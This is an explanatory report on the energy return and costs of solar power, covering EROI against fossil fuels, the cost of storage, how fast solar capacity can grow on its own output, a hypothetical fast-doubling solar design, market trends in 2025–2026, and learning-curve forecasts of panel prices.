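The model's other weak assumption is that a kilowatt of panels or turbines takes as much material in 2060 as at the start, although more recycling does reduce the energy needed per kilogram. When the EROI is lowest, wind and solar account for about 70 percent of all the energy invested. If capacity doubled four times and embodied energy per kilowatt fell by 12 percent with each doubling, the energy invested in wind and solar at that point would be 40 percent lower, and the lowest EROI would be a little over 4.

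### Why solar electricity needs a lower return than fuel

These comparisons leave out how efficiently the energy is used after delivery. A petrol engine loses most of the energy in its fuel as heat. If petrol has an EROI of 8 and the engine turns a quarter of its energy into motion, each unit of energy invested in petrol yields 2 units of motion. An electric car that turns 80 percent of its electricity into motion needs an EROI of only 2.5 to match this.

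Aramendia and colleagues made this calculation for all fossil fuels, using energy statistics for 1971–2020. An earlier study, *Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels* (Brockway, Owen and Brand-Correa, 2019), found that an EROI of about 30 at the mine or well fell to about 6 by the time the energy reached users. With newer data, Aramendia and colleagues put the delivered figure at 8.5 in 2020. Boilers, engines and other devices then turn about 41 percent of that energy into useful heat, motion or light, so the useful return is 3.5. Oil products have the lowest useful return, at 2.0, while natural gas, which mostly provides heat, has a useful return of 9.5.

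To find the EROI that renewable electricity needs, they compare the net useful energy from each source. Investing one unit in fossil fuels yields 3.5 useful units, but the invested unit could itself have provided 0.41, so the gain is about 3.1. Their results imply that electric devices would do the same jobs with an average efficiency of about 86 percent. The required EROI then satisfies

0.86 × (EROI − 1) = 3.1,

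which gives 4.6. The answer varies a lot between uses.

| Use | Useful return from fossil fuels | EROI that electricity needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Road transport | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Mechanical work | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Medium-temperature heat | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Low-temperature heat | 14.1 | 14.3 |
| All uses | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The figures for heat assume ordinary electric heaters, which have little advantage over a gas boiler. A heat pump moves heat from outdoors instead of generating it, and can deliver about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. If heat pumps supplied most heat below 100 °C, the EROI needed for all uses would fall from 4.6 to 2.2. Making the heat pumps would take some extra energy.

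After adjusting for storage and curtailment, Aramendia and colleagues found that solar still had a higher energy return than the average fossil mix in all eight national plans they examined, though often not higher than coal or gas alone. The solar-and-battery system is a harder test. At the sunny site, its EROI is 5.9 before accounting for the grid and 4.4 after, so it roughly matches today's fossil fuels. At a cloudy site where the panels alone have an EROI of 6, the system's EROI is only 3.8 before the grid and 2.8 after. That is too low to match fossil fuels if the electricity runs ordinary heaters, but high enough if it runs heat pumps.

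The advantage disappears where electricity can't replace a wasteful engine or boiler. Heat pumps don't reach the temperatures that glass and cement need, and electric furnaces save little energy, so electricity would need an EROI of around 10 to match gas. Long-distance aircraft would probably burn synthetic fuel. If making the fuel wasted half of the electricity, a solar system with an EROI of 5.9 would supply it at an EROI below 3, compared with an average of 8.5 for fossil fuels as delivered. Chemical plants use oil and gas as sources of carbon and hydrogen, and Aramendia and colleagues leave such uses out of their calculation. An economy with a lot of heavy industry would therefore gain less from electrification than one that mainly ran vehicles and motors.

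Costs provide a rough check on the energy figures. In *Thermo-economic principles to assess the global economic sustainability of solar photovoltaics*, Di Meglio, Fanti and colleagues (2026) start from evidence that economies struggle when energy spending exceeds roughly 10 to 12 percent of GDP. They derive a limit for electricity of about 14 cents per kWh. Electricity from large solar farms stays within this limit without subsidies, but adding storage brings its cost close to the limit. Both the cost and energy figures show that storage is a serious burden, although the prices also include permits, sales and wages, which are poor indicators of energy use.

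### Could factories follow the sun?

Weißbach and colleagues reject any plan that makes industry schedule production around the weather, because manufacturers need dependable power. They need it partly because people don't want to work shifts that change with the weather. Robots could work whenever electricity was cheap, but their owners would lose output while the robots stood idle.

The robot in the installation example costs $30,000 and draws 1 kilowatt, so running it through the 15 hours without direct solar power takes 15 kWh of storage. Battery packs cost about $115 per kWh in 2024 (Di Meglio et al.), so the storage would cost about $1,700, or $3,500 if the rest of the battery system costs as much as the packs. If the robot worked only during the nine sunny hours, its owner would need 1.7 more robots to get the same work done, at a cost of $50,000, so buying the battery is clearly better.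 The two options cost about the same for equipment that costs $2,000 per kilowatt it draws. Stopping every night therefore makes sense only for cheap machines that use a lot of electricity, such as simple heaters and perhaps some pumps and rock crushers.

In long shortages, however, stopping the robot is cheaper than running it on batteries. Batteries that could run it for ten days would cost about $28,000, nearly as much as the robot. Stopping it for ten days a year would lose less than 3 percent of its output, and about $850 worth of extra robots could make up the loss. Factories that can stop during long shortages could therefore avoid most of the ten-day storage that Weißbach and colleagues assumed, even if they otherwise ran every night. Homes, hospitals and furnaces that crack if they cool would still need power during those days.

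Shifting work to the daytime would raise the EROI only moderately. If a quarter of electricity use in the solar-and-battery system moved to sunny hours, the system's EROI before accounting for the grid would rise from 5.9 to 6.5, and if half moved, it would rise to 7.4. Leaving machines idle doesn't necessarily waste the energy used to make them, because machines that wear out through use last more years when they run less. But it does slow growth, as Binder's estimates for different factory hours show.

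### What would settle the system-level figure

Measuring the energy used to make a new iron-phosphate grid battery, and recording how many cycles such batteries last, would give a reliable ESOI to replace the figure of 11. The new figure would probably raise the estimated EROI of a solar-and-battery system by about 1.

The allowance for indirect energy matters more, because it can halve the calculated energy return. Researchers could settle much of this by adding up the energy that went into one recent solar farm, its batteries and its grid connection, using both factory records and economy-wide spending data. They would need to leave out wages and avoid counting any input twice. They would also need to do the same for a gas field and its power station, including the rigs and pipelines that current fossil estimates omit.

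The worked example assumes the shares of electricity that are stored and curtailed. An hourly simulation using several decades of real weather could calculate these shares instead, if it could trade off more panels, more batteries, longer power lines and idle factories against one another. Running it for a desert and for northern Europe would show how much storage and curtailment an automated economy could avoid by building its factories where the sun shines all year.

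## How fast can solar power expand on its own output?

A fast-growing solar industry uses a much larger share of its output for construction than one that only replaces old panels. Above a growth rate of roughly one divided by the energy payback time, construction would take more energy than all the existing panels generate. Current systems have a payback time of one to one and a half years, so solar power could double about once a year if all its output went into building more. Its actual doubling time was a little under three years in 2025 and is nearly four in 2026. Binder has designed, on paper, a solar power system that could double in about two weeks.

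### How much of its output a growing industry needs

Suppose factories finish panels this year that will generate an amount a of electricity annually, and that this amount grows at a continuous rate g. Panels last L years and generate steadily. The panels now in use are those built over the past L years, so their combined output is

P = ∫₀ᴸ a·e^(−gs) ds = a(1 − e^(−gL))/g.

If the payback time is T, building this year's panels takes T·a. The share of solar output that goes into building more panels is therefore

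f = T·a/P = T·g/(1 − e^(−gL)).

When growth is close to zero, 1 − e^(−gL) is close to gL, so f is close to T/L, which is 1/EROI. When growth is fast, nearly all the panels are new, so few need replacing and f is close to T·g. Without energy from elsewhere, f can't exceed 1, so growth can't exceed 1/T.

The table gives f for a 25-year life and three payback times.

| Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) | T = 1 year | T = 1.57 years | T = 3.5 years |
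|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 4% | 6% | 14% |
| 0.03 | 23 | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | 11% | 17% | 38% |
| 0.24 | 2.9 | 24% | 38% | 84% |
| 0.35 | 2.0 | 35% | 54% | 121% |
| 0.69 | 1.0 | 69% | 109% | 243% |

Philipps and Warmuth report growth of 27 percent a year for the solar market, which is equivalent to a continuous growth rate of 0.24. At that rate, an industry with a one-year payback uses six times as large a share of its output as it would if it were not growing.

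Panel life hardly affects the maximum growth rate. With a one-year payback, reducing the life from 25 years to 5 lowers it only from 1.00 to 0.99. Construction delays matter more. If builders use the energy half a year before a solar farm starts work, the share of output needed for growth, f, rises by a factor of e^(0.5g). Doubling in two years with a payback of 1.57 years then takes 65 percent of output instead of 54.

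The right value of T depends on how the factories use energy. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) quotes paybacks of 0.9 to 1.1 years from Fraunhofer ISE, which count a panel's output as primary-energy equivalent. Without that conversion, a current ground-mounted system takes about 4,600 kWh of primary energy per kilowatt to build and generates 1,300 kWh a year in average sunshine, a payback of 3.5 years. But the 4,600 kWh includes heat lost in power stations, which factories running on solar power would avoid. If electricity provides 80 percent of the energy that reaches the factories, as the IEA reports for panel manufacturing, and could replace the remaining fuel unit for unit, the system would take about 1,600 kWh of electricity per kilowatt to build, a payback of 1.2 years. Mounts need more steel, and therefore more fuel, than this estimate allows for, so a value between 1 and 1.6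 seems reasonable for large solar farms without storage.

Batteries lengthen the energy payback time. *Can we afford storage?* (Carbajales-Dale, Barnhart and Benson, 2014) estimated that making enough batteries to smooth a day's output takes about 0.37 kWh of electricity per watt of panels. A watt of panels then generated about 1 kWh a year, so the batteries add more than a third of a year to the payback time. For a system with a one-year payback, this lowers the maximum growth rate from 1.00 to 0.73 per year. The calculation leaves out the electricity lost in the batteries and the energy needed to replace them.

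### When solar became a net source of energy

Since at least 1981, when D. P. Grimmer wrote about "solar energy breeders", researchers have worried that a fast-growing solar industry could use more energy than it supplies. One later estimate put the sustainable growth rate for single-crystal panels at only about 7 percent a year. Louwen, van Sark and colleagues (2016), in *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance*, point out that this estimate held the energy needed per panel fixed, when it was falling.

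The worry was justified for a while. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University compared the electricity from all the world's panels with the energy used to make and install new ones. *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013) reports their finding that the industry consumed 75 percent more energy than it produced around 2008. In 2012 it probably produced more than it consumed for the first time since the boom began in 2000. Dale and Benson expected its surplus to make up for the energy deficit built up since 2000 at some point between 2015 and 2020.

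Carbajales-Dale and colleagues extended this work to individual technologies. They call f the fractional reinvestment. Each technology's f for 2012 is its payback time multiplied by the growth rate of its installed capacity.

| Type of panel | Payback (years) | Growth in 2012 | Share of output reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-crystal silicon | 2.03 | 65% | 132% |
| Copper indium gallium selenide | 1.05 | 114% | 120% |
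| Multi-crystalline silicon | 1.46 | 54% | 79% |
| Cadmium telluride | 0.85 | 81% | 69% |
| Amorphous silicon | 2.08 | 32% | 67% |
| Ribbon silicon | 1.34 | 21% | 28% |

Copper indium gallium selenide panels had one of the shortest energy payback times but still ran an energy deficit, because their capacity more than doubled in a year. Ribbon silicon panels had a large energy surplus, mainly because demand for them was low.

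Louwen and colleagues went back further, using 40 studies published between 1976 and 2014, and found a learning rate of 12 to 13 percent for embodied energy. Energy payback time fell from around five years in 1992 to about one year by the time they wrote. Capacity grew by an average of 45 percent a year from 1975 to 2015. An industry can sustain that pace on its own output only if its payback time is under 2.7 years. By their central estimate, solar power had generated as much energy by 2011 as had been invested in it.

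The repayment date is uncertain, mainly because nobody recorded how much electricity early panels generated. United Nations statistics for 1992 imply that American panels produced over 17,000 kWh per kilowatt, about twice what they could have produced in full sun day and night. Louwen and colleagues therefore assumed that the performance ratio rose steadily from 0.5 in 1975 to 0.8 in 2015. If it had stayed at 0.5, the latest plausible repayment date would be 2017 or 2018. Both studies treat a unit of solar electricity as worth about three units of fuel. Without that conversion, the industry would have stayed in deficit longer.

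Recent figures allow a rough update. According to IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025), the world had over 2,200 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels at the start of 2025, enough to generate about 2,950 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year, at least a tenth of the world's electricity. The IEA counts 634 GW of new panels in 2025, which will generate about 820 TWh a year in average sunshine. Building them took 28 percent of that year's solar output if their energy payback time is one year, or 44 percent if it is 1.57 years, leaving a large surplus in both cases.

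The surplus almost vanishes if a unit of fuel counts as much as a unit of electricity. At 4,600 kWh per kilowatt, making the new panels took 2,900 TWh of primary energy, nearly as much as solar power generated in electricity. This comparison overstates the problem, because the estimate of energy per panel dates from 2016 and includes the heat lost in coal plants. But the choice of how to count fuel explains how people can disagree about whether the solar industry has yet supplied any net energy.

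Actual output may also be lower than the 1,300 kWh per kilowatt used in these calculations. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* reports that solar generation rose by 600 TWh in 2025. Dividing this by the capacity added over the preceding year or so gives just under 1,000 kWh per kilowatt. Curtailment, poorly placed rooftop panels and differences in how agencies count capacity could explain some of the gap. If the lower figure is right, payback times are about a third longer.

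Dale and Benson calculated how much of the world's electricity would go into building solar panels if solar power supplied a tenth of that electricity by 2020. Building them would take about 9 percent at the payback times of 2013, but less than 2 percent if the energy needed per panel kept falling. Solar power reached a tenth of world electricity about five years late, and building panels took roughly 3 percent. This was much closer to the optimistic forecast, partly because solar power grew more slowly than they had assumed.

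### Solar power as the slowest sector to copy itself

The formula for f covers only the energy that goes into panels. In the fourth part of his series, Binder uses American input-output tables to include everything else that a growing economy must build. For each industry, he calculates how long its equipment and buildings must operate to produce the amount of its own product needed to rebuild them, including the amount used throughout the supply chain. This takes about 29 days for machine tools, 18 for steel and 10 for computing. Oil and gas extraction takes 41 days, the longest of any sector today.

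If electricity from large solar farms replaces fossil fuels, the electricity sector's payback is 1.57 years, which limits the sector's growth to 0.64 a year. The economy as a whole can grow at no more than 0.48 a year, because the steel, machines and factories that the solar farms need have to grow with them. With the present energy mix, the economy's maximum is 1.15 a year. An economy on solar power would therefore take 17 months to double instead of 7. These rates assume full automation, factories running at emergency levels and no offices, so they are higher than Binder's main estimates.

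Making energy free would raise the growth rate of an economy that burns fossil fuels only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months. A shortage of steel and machine tools would then limit growth. Cheap energy is therefore worth much more to a solar economy, where it could triple the growth rate.

Energy is the tightest constraint in Binder's solar economy, but how tight depends on the design of the solar power system. Current panels have to survive at least 25 years of hail, frost and damp, and most of their weight is there to protect them.

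### A solar system designed to copy itself quickly

Binder asks how short the payback time could become if engineers designed for speed. In an economy that doubles within months, most panels are nearly new, so a 25-year life is mostly wasted. He therefore designs every part to last one year, using only as much material as that requires.

The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, similar to the sheeting that farmers spread over fields. Machines would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Both are perovskites, a family of crystals that capture sunlight in far thinner layers than silicon can. The two layers absorb different parts of the spectrum, an arrangement called a tandem cell. A square metre of the film weighs about 100 grams, compared with more than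 11 kilograms for a current panel with glass on both faces.

Making that square metre takes about 4.1 MJ. At 25 percent efficiency in good sunshine, it averages 40 watts over day and night, so it takes little more than a day to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

Carrying the power takes more energy than generating it. Binder's main design sends electricity 1,000 kilometres on aluminium cables hung from steel towers. It stores power for the night in iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron when they charge and let it rust again when they discharge. These batteries lose about 45 percent of the electricity put into them, but their main ingredient is almost free.

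| Part of the system | Energy to build, per watt delivered (MJ) | Days of output |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, towers and converters | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

With a one-year life and an energy payback time of 10.4 days, the system has an EROI of 35. It would therefore be a good energy source even in an economy that had stopped growing, if replacing all of it every year were practical.

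These figures use the energy that factories need today to make each kilogram of plastic, aluminium or steel. If factories used only the physical minimum energy for each material, the energy payback time would be 3.4 days. The best current aluminium and steel plants already use only about twice their minimum, so most of the improvement over today's solar farms has to come from using less material.

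### Adding the factories

Smelters, wire mills and delivery vehicles also take energy to build. In a mature economy this adds little to the energy used per product, because the energy used to build a machine is spread over many years of output. But an economy that doubles in weeks has to build machines as fast as it builds panels.

Suppose a machine must run for B days before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. If the number of machines grows at a rate g per day, building the new ones takes gB units of energy for every unit that passes through the existing ones. A step that contributes t days to the payback time therefore contributes t(1 + gB) days once the energy used to build its machines is included. An aluminium smelting pot, for example, takes 2.6 million MJ to build, and its yearly output of about 810 tonnes carries 62 million MJ, so B is about 16 days.

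Binder estimated t and B for 36 processes. The values of t add up to 10.4 days, and the products t·B add up to 154. The payback time is then 10.4 + 154g days, and since the system can grow no faster than one divided by its payback time,

154g² + 10.4g = 1.

The solution is g = 0.054 per day, so the system doubles every 13 days. The payback time rises to 18.7 days, which means that factories and vehicles take almost as much energy as the solar power system itself.

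Delays slow the expansion further. Refining copper takes a week, a panel laid at dusk generates nothing until morning, and Binder expects most plants to take two to three weeks to build and start up. The table includes his results for shorter lines and for systems without storage, whose factories don't run at night.

| Design | Payback without factories (days) | Doubling time (days) | Doubling time with delays (days) |
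|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

Binder also replaced his lightweight factories with ones that have as much equipment per unit of output as American industry had in 2017. The main design then doubles every 32 days, not counting delays.

### How much could go wrong?

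Nobody has built this system, and several of its parts don't yet exist in the required form, but the equation shows which failures would matter.

Perovskite tandems have reached 28 percent efficiency in laboratories but aren't in mass production, and they decay when moisture or oxygen gets in. Even if everything in the system wore out after one month instead of a year, the doubling time before delays would rise only from 13 days to about 16. But the system would be much less useful once it stopped growing, because its EROI would be below 3 and replacing it would take more than a third of its electricity. If protecting the perovskites took so much extra material that the film embodied ten times as much energy, the doubling time would be about 22 days.

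The battery is a weaker point. One of its catalysts has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, but it needs to last most of a year. Binder's alternative is a simpler catalyst that lowers the efficiency from 55 percent to 50, which would do little harm. But he also estimates that the battery takes only 3.8 units of energy to build for each unit it can hold, while the lithium-ion batteries in the storage calculations above take about 450. At 450 units, half a day of storage would add more than 200 days to the energy payback time. If the iron-air battery needed materials comparable to those of a commercial battery, it would be better to have no storage.

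Binder estimates that a system without storage could still double in about three weeks, provided that its factories can stop every night. Aluminium smelters can't, because the molten salt in their pots solidifies if the power is off for more than a few hours, and aluminium smelting is the largest single item in his calculation. The smelters would need their own night supply or a different design.

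Weather could also slow growth. The storage covers about 12 hours, so a week of heavy cloud would stop most of the machines. Each extra day of storage would add 3.8 days to the payback time. Storms might tear up thin-film panels, but losing a tenth of the panels every month would reduce the growth rate by less than 7 percent. Winter could be more serious, because a system that doubles in two weeks can't rely on the year's average sunshine. Growth far from the equator would slow for months at a time.

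The estimates may be wrong. Binder designed the system with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7, and used a later version to estimate how much each factory would weigh and how long it would take to build. He compared the ten most important factories with the corresponding American industries. Most of his plants need between a sixth as much equipment and the same amount, but delivery needs only a nineteenth as much because he assumes the vehicles run around the clock.

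The 32-day figure is a good answer to doubts about the factories but not about the solar system, because it assumes the same film, batteries and cables. If Binder has left out so much that the system and its factories really take ten times as much energy, the doubling time would be 81 days, which is still much faster than any energy source has ever grown. The broad conclusion can therefore hold even if the details are wrong, as long as a panel can work for at least a few months with far less material than manufacturers use now. A field trial of a few hectares could test that fairly cheaply.

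The calculation also gives an upper bound on growth, because it assumes that all the electricity goes into building more of the system and includes only the industries that supply it. If half the electricity went to other uses, the main design would double in 21 days instead of 13, and if nine-tenths did, it would double in 81 days. Including other industries can only lower the limit, because they need energy and equipment too.

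Those other industries would probably limit how fast the economy could grow. By Binder's tables, the American economy could double no faster than about every five and a half months even if energy were free, so solar power that could double in two weeks would soon generate more than the economy's machines could use. He thinks vehicles, robots and chips could be harder to multiply than solar power, because their supply chains are longer and they are harder to analyse from basic physics. His design is therefore good evidence that energy payback need not limit an automated economy to doubling every year or two, but very weak evidence that any economy would double in weeks.

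### Solar growth in 2025 and 2026

The solar industry is growing far more slowly than even the limit for ordinary panels allows. Installations rose from 465 GW in 2023 to 601 GW in 2024, according to IEA PVPS, and the IEA's figure for 2025 is 634 GW. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA expects 547 GW in 2026, a 14 percent fall and the first in more than a decade. BloombergNEF forecasts 556 GW, down from its August forecast of 649 GW.

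In *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*, Kizhakedath (2026) gives a higher total for 2025 but also expects a fall. The consultancy Intertek CEA forecasts close to 650 GW for 2026, roughly level with 2025 (*Global solar nears 650 GW in 2026*, 2026).

Installed capacity still rises in a year when installations fall. On the IEA's figures, it grew by about 29 percent in 2025 and will grow by 19 percent in 2026. With a one-year energy payback, the share of solar output needed to build new panels falls from 28 percent to about 19 percent. But capacity can't keep growing exponentially unless panel production does too, and production has stopped growing exponentially for now.

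A shortage of factories isn't the reason, because the world could make 1,405 GW of panels a year in 2024, more than twice what people installed, according to pv magazine's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025). Axis Intelligence's *China Solar Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that China made 620 GW in 2025 with factories that could have made 1,100 GW.

China's government is trying to shrink the surplus. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes new standards on energy use and cost accounting that should stop companies selling below cost and push weaker ones out of the market. Lu (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Yicai, says that Chinese producers of purified silicon planned to make about 105,000 tonnes in October 2026, 13 percent less than in September, and that their trade association expected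 further cuts in November. At 2 grams per watt, a year of production at October's reduced rate would still be enough for about 630 GW of panels.

A shortage of profitable places to sell the power is limiting solar growth. BloombergNEF expects China to install 37 percent less solar capacity in 2026 than in 2025, because a reform now makes solar and wind farms sell their electricity on the open market, at far lower prices than before. Øvrebø adds that several other large markets are nearly saturated, and that solar farms there must switch off for more hours to avoid overloading the grid.

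Both forecasters expect growth to resume in 2027, but slowly. The IEA predicts 632 GW of installations in 2030, about the same as in 2025. It forecasts a total of 3.6 TW for 2026–2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That would take the world from about 2.8 TW of panels to 6.4 TW, a doubling time of five years. Building the new panels would need only about 14 percent of solar output.

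Full automation could remove the main obstacle, because machines that needed no workers would give cheap midday electricity many more uses. If demand were strong enough to run every existing panel factory at full capacity, a year's production would increase the world's solar capacity by about half from its level at the start of 2026. With an energy payback time of one year, making those panels would take about 1,800 TWh, which is half of all solar output but only 6 percent of the world's electricity. Other power stations could supply that energy in the early years, as they did before 2012, when making panels used more energy than solar power produced. Payback time would begin to limit growth only once solar power supplied most of the electricity and the number of panel factories was multiplying.

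## Will solar power keep getting cheaper?

Solar panels cost about 9 cents per watt at the end of 2025, and they will probably get cheaper as production grows. But panels now make up only about a sixth of the cost of a large solar farm in Europe or Asia, so even free panels would lower the cost of solar electricity by less than a fifth. Larger savings would have to come from mounts, cables, labour, finance and batteries. Full automation would reduce the cost of labour, but a very fast-growing economy would have very high interest rates, which would make solar power more expensive.

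### Wright's law and the learning rate

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Many other products have followed the same pattern, now known as Wright's law:

c = c₁ · Q^(−b).

Q is the total number of units ever made, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 26 percent means that 2^(−b) is 0.74 and b is 0.43. Five doublings reduce the cost to 0.74⁵, or 22 percent, of its starting level, and ten reduce it to 5 percent.

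Each doubling of total production requires making as many panels as have been made so far. Manufacturers had shipped about 3.2 terawatts (TW) of panels by the end of 2025. Five doublings from that total would bring it to about 100 TW and lower the price from 9 cents per watt to 2 cents. Ten doublings from the 2025 total would bring it to more than 3,000 TW and lower the price to less than half a cent per watt.

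The price therefore falls faster when cumulative production grows faster. At a continuous growth rate of g, the price falls at a rate of b·g. Cumulative shipments grew by 29 percent in 2025, which should have lowered the price by about 10 percent. If they doubled every year, the price would fall by 26 percent a year.

### Half a century of prices

ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's yearly technology roadmap, calculates a learning rate of 26.0 percent from panel prices between 1976 and 2025. Philipps and Warmuth give 26.7 percent. The roadmap's figure was 24.9 percent two years earlier, and it rose because prices fell very steeply in 2023 and 2024.

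The price then rose by about 1 cent in 2025, to 9 cents per watt, instead of falling by the expected 10 percent. Companies shipped 706 GW of panels, almost the same as in 2024. One year's rise is weak evidence that the long decline has ended, since prices have strayed far from the trend before, especially between 2003 and 2012.

The choice of years matters more. Using only prices since 2006, ITRPV finds a learning rate of 40.8 percent. At that rate, ten doublings would reduce the price to 0.5 percent of its starting level, compared with 5 percent at a learning rate of 26 percent. But a silicon shortage was raising panel prices in 2006, and a surplus of factories was lowering them in 2025. The change in price between those years therefore exaggerates how much the technology improved, so 26 percent is the better guide.

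Small differences in the data can move a forecast by decades. *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (Nemet, 2005) compared two surveys of world panel prices, which gave learning rates of 26 and 17 percent. If the industry grew by 15 percent a year, panels would reach 30 cents per watt in 2039 at the first rate and in 2067 at the second. Panels had fallen below that price by 2024, mainly because the industry grew much faster than 15 percent a year.

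### Why price can differ from cost

Wright's law describes the cost of production, but most of the data are prices, which can diverge from costs for years. Many Chinese manufacturers have been selling below cost because of the surplus of factories. Some of the fall in price since 2023 therefore came from losses borne by their shareholders and lenders, not from cheaper production.

That fall was unusually large. According to ITRPV, panels last cost more than 20 cents per watt in 2023. Cumulative shipments rose by about 80 percent over the next two years, so a learning rate of 26 percent would have lowered a price of 20 cents to roughly 15 or 16 cents. The actual price was 9 cents. If competition eases and manufacturers become profitable again, the price could rise by several cents even as the technology improves.

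PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) attributes the recent increase mainly to Chinese reforms that stopped companies from adding more factories. Silver also puts upward pressure on prices. Manufacturers print thin silver lines on each cell to collect the current, and the panels shipped in 2025 used 7,244 tonnes of silver, about a fifth of the world's supply. At the June 2026 price of $2,452 per kilogram, the silver in a typical new cell costs about 2.5 cents per watt, more than a quarter of the panel's price, down from 3.7 cents at January's record silver price.

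Governments also affect prices. Factory subsidies lower them, while tariffs and other trade restrictions help explain why, by ITRPV's figures, American buyers pay 17 to 23 cents per watt more than buyers in Europe and Asia. American prices are therefore a poor guide to how cheaply an automated economy could make panels.

### What made panels cheaper?

Wright's law describes the fall in cost without explaining it. Nemet therefore built a model of how each change in panels and factories affected the cost of panels. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik improved on this method and extended it to 2012 in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018). They estimate that panels cost $29 per watt to make in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars.

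In their model, the cost per watt is the sum of three parts, for silicon, other materials, and the running of the factory, divided by the power of a panel and the share of production that passes inspection. The third part depends on factory size:

factory cost per panel = p · (K/K₀)^(−0.27),

where K is the number of panels the factory makes in a year, K₀ is the output of a reference factory, and p is that factory's cost per panel. A factory ten times as large has 46 percent lower costs of this kind for each panel.

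The table gives each cause's share of the fall in cost. A negative share means that the item raised the cost.

| Cause | Nemet, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 30% | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | – | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | 12% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per panel | 3% | 15% | 8% | 14% |
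| Larger wafers | 3% | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 43% | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer rejects | 2% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other and unexplained | 7% | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The two studies disagree most about factory size. Nemet applied the savings from larger factories to all costs, including materials, and left out the falling cost of materials other than silicon. Kavlak and colleagues applied them only to labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. Their choice is more plausible for the early years, since glass does not become much cheaper just because the factory using it is larger. Factory size became important after 2001, when a typical plant grew from 13 to 1,000 MW a year.

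Kavlak and colleagues then grouped the causes by type of activity. They attribute 59 percent of the fall between 1980 and 2012 to research and development, 22 percent to economies of scale and only 7 percent to learning by doing, which they define as small improvements from repeating routine production. The remaining 12 percent came mainly from progress in the computer chip industry that made silicon cheaper. This grouping involves judgement. For instance, they credit thinner wafers entirely to research, although factory experience may have helped.

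These results weaken the usual explanation for Wright's law, which is that workers and managers get better with practice. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, adds that universities and government laboratories, which had no experience of mass production, made 10 of 16 breakthroughs in cell efficiency. But production volume mattered, because a growing market paid for larger factories and gave companies a reason to do research. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, caused about 60 percent of the fall in cost. This assumes that companies did half of the useful research. If they did none, the share would still be about a third.

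### Experience or the passage of time?

Suppose panels would have become cheaper by 10 percent a year however many people bought. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, Wright's law gives

ln c = ln c₀ − b·r·t,

where c₀ is the cost at the start and t is time in years. This is exactly the same as a fixed yearly percentage fall, a rule that researchers call a generalised Moore's law. A steady history therefore fits both equally well. In solar's case, b is 0.43 and cumulative shipments have recently grown at a continuous rate of about 0.25 a year, which gives a fall of about 10 percent a year. That is also the average yearly fall in the historical data.

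In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested both rules on 51 products and found that they forecast about equally well, because production of most products had grown smoothly. Only products whose production grew erratically could show which rule forecasts better. Even a close relationship between production and cost wouldn't show which caused which, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues also cite research by Magee and others, who measured experience by patents and found technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially even though experience had not grown exponentially.

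The present slowdown in the solar market may not show whether Wright's law or a fixed yearly trend better predicts panel prices. The IEA's forecast implies that installed capacity will take about five years to double. If cumulative production also doubles in that time, Wright's law predicts a 26 percent fall in price, while a fixed trend of 10 percent a year predicts about 39 percent. But panel prices typically deviate from their trend by about 15 percent in a single year, and those deviations accumulate, so five years of prices could easily fit either prediction.

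The difference would be much larger in an automated economy. If cumulative production doubled every year for ten years, the price would fall to 5 percent of its starting level under Wright's law, but only to 37 percent under the fixed trend. The causes that Kavlak and colleagues identify suggest a result somewhere in between. Larger factories can reduce costs as soon as they open. Research takes time, though automated laboratories might speed it up.

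### How good have the forecasts been?

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the fixed-trend rule on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology they went back to a past year, calculated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, and predicted the cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. They found that the average squared error grew roughly in proportion to

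τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes behind the forecast. The first term comes from random shocks that add up over time. The second comes from mistakes in estimating the trend, and it shrinks with more data. With five yearly changes, the typical error 20 years ahead is about three times as large as the error 5 years ahead.

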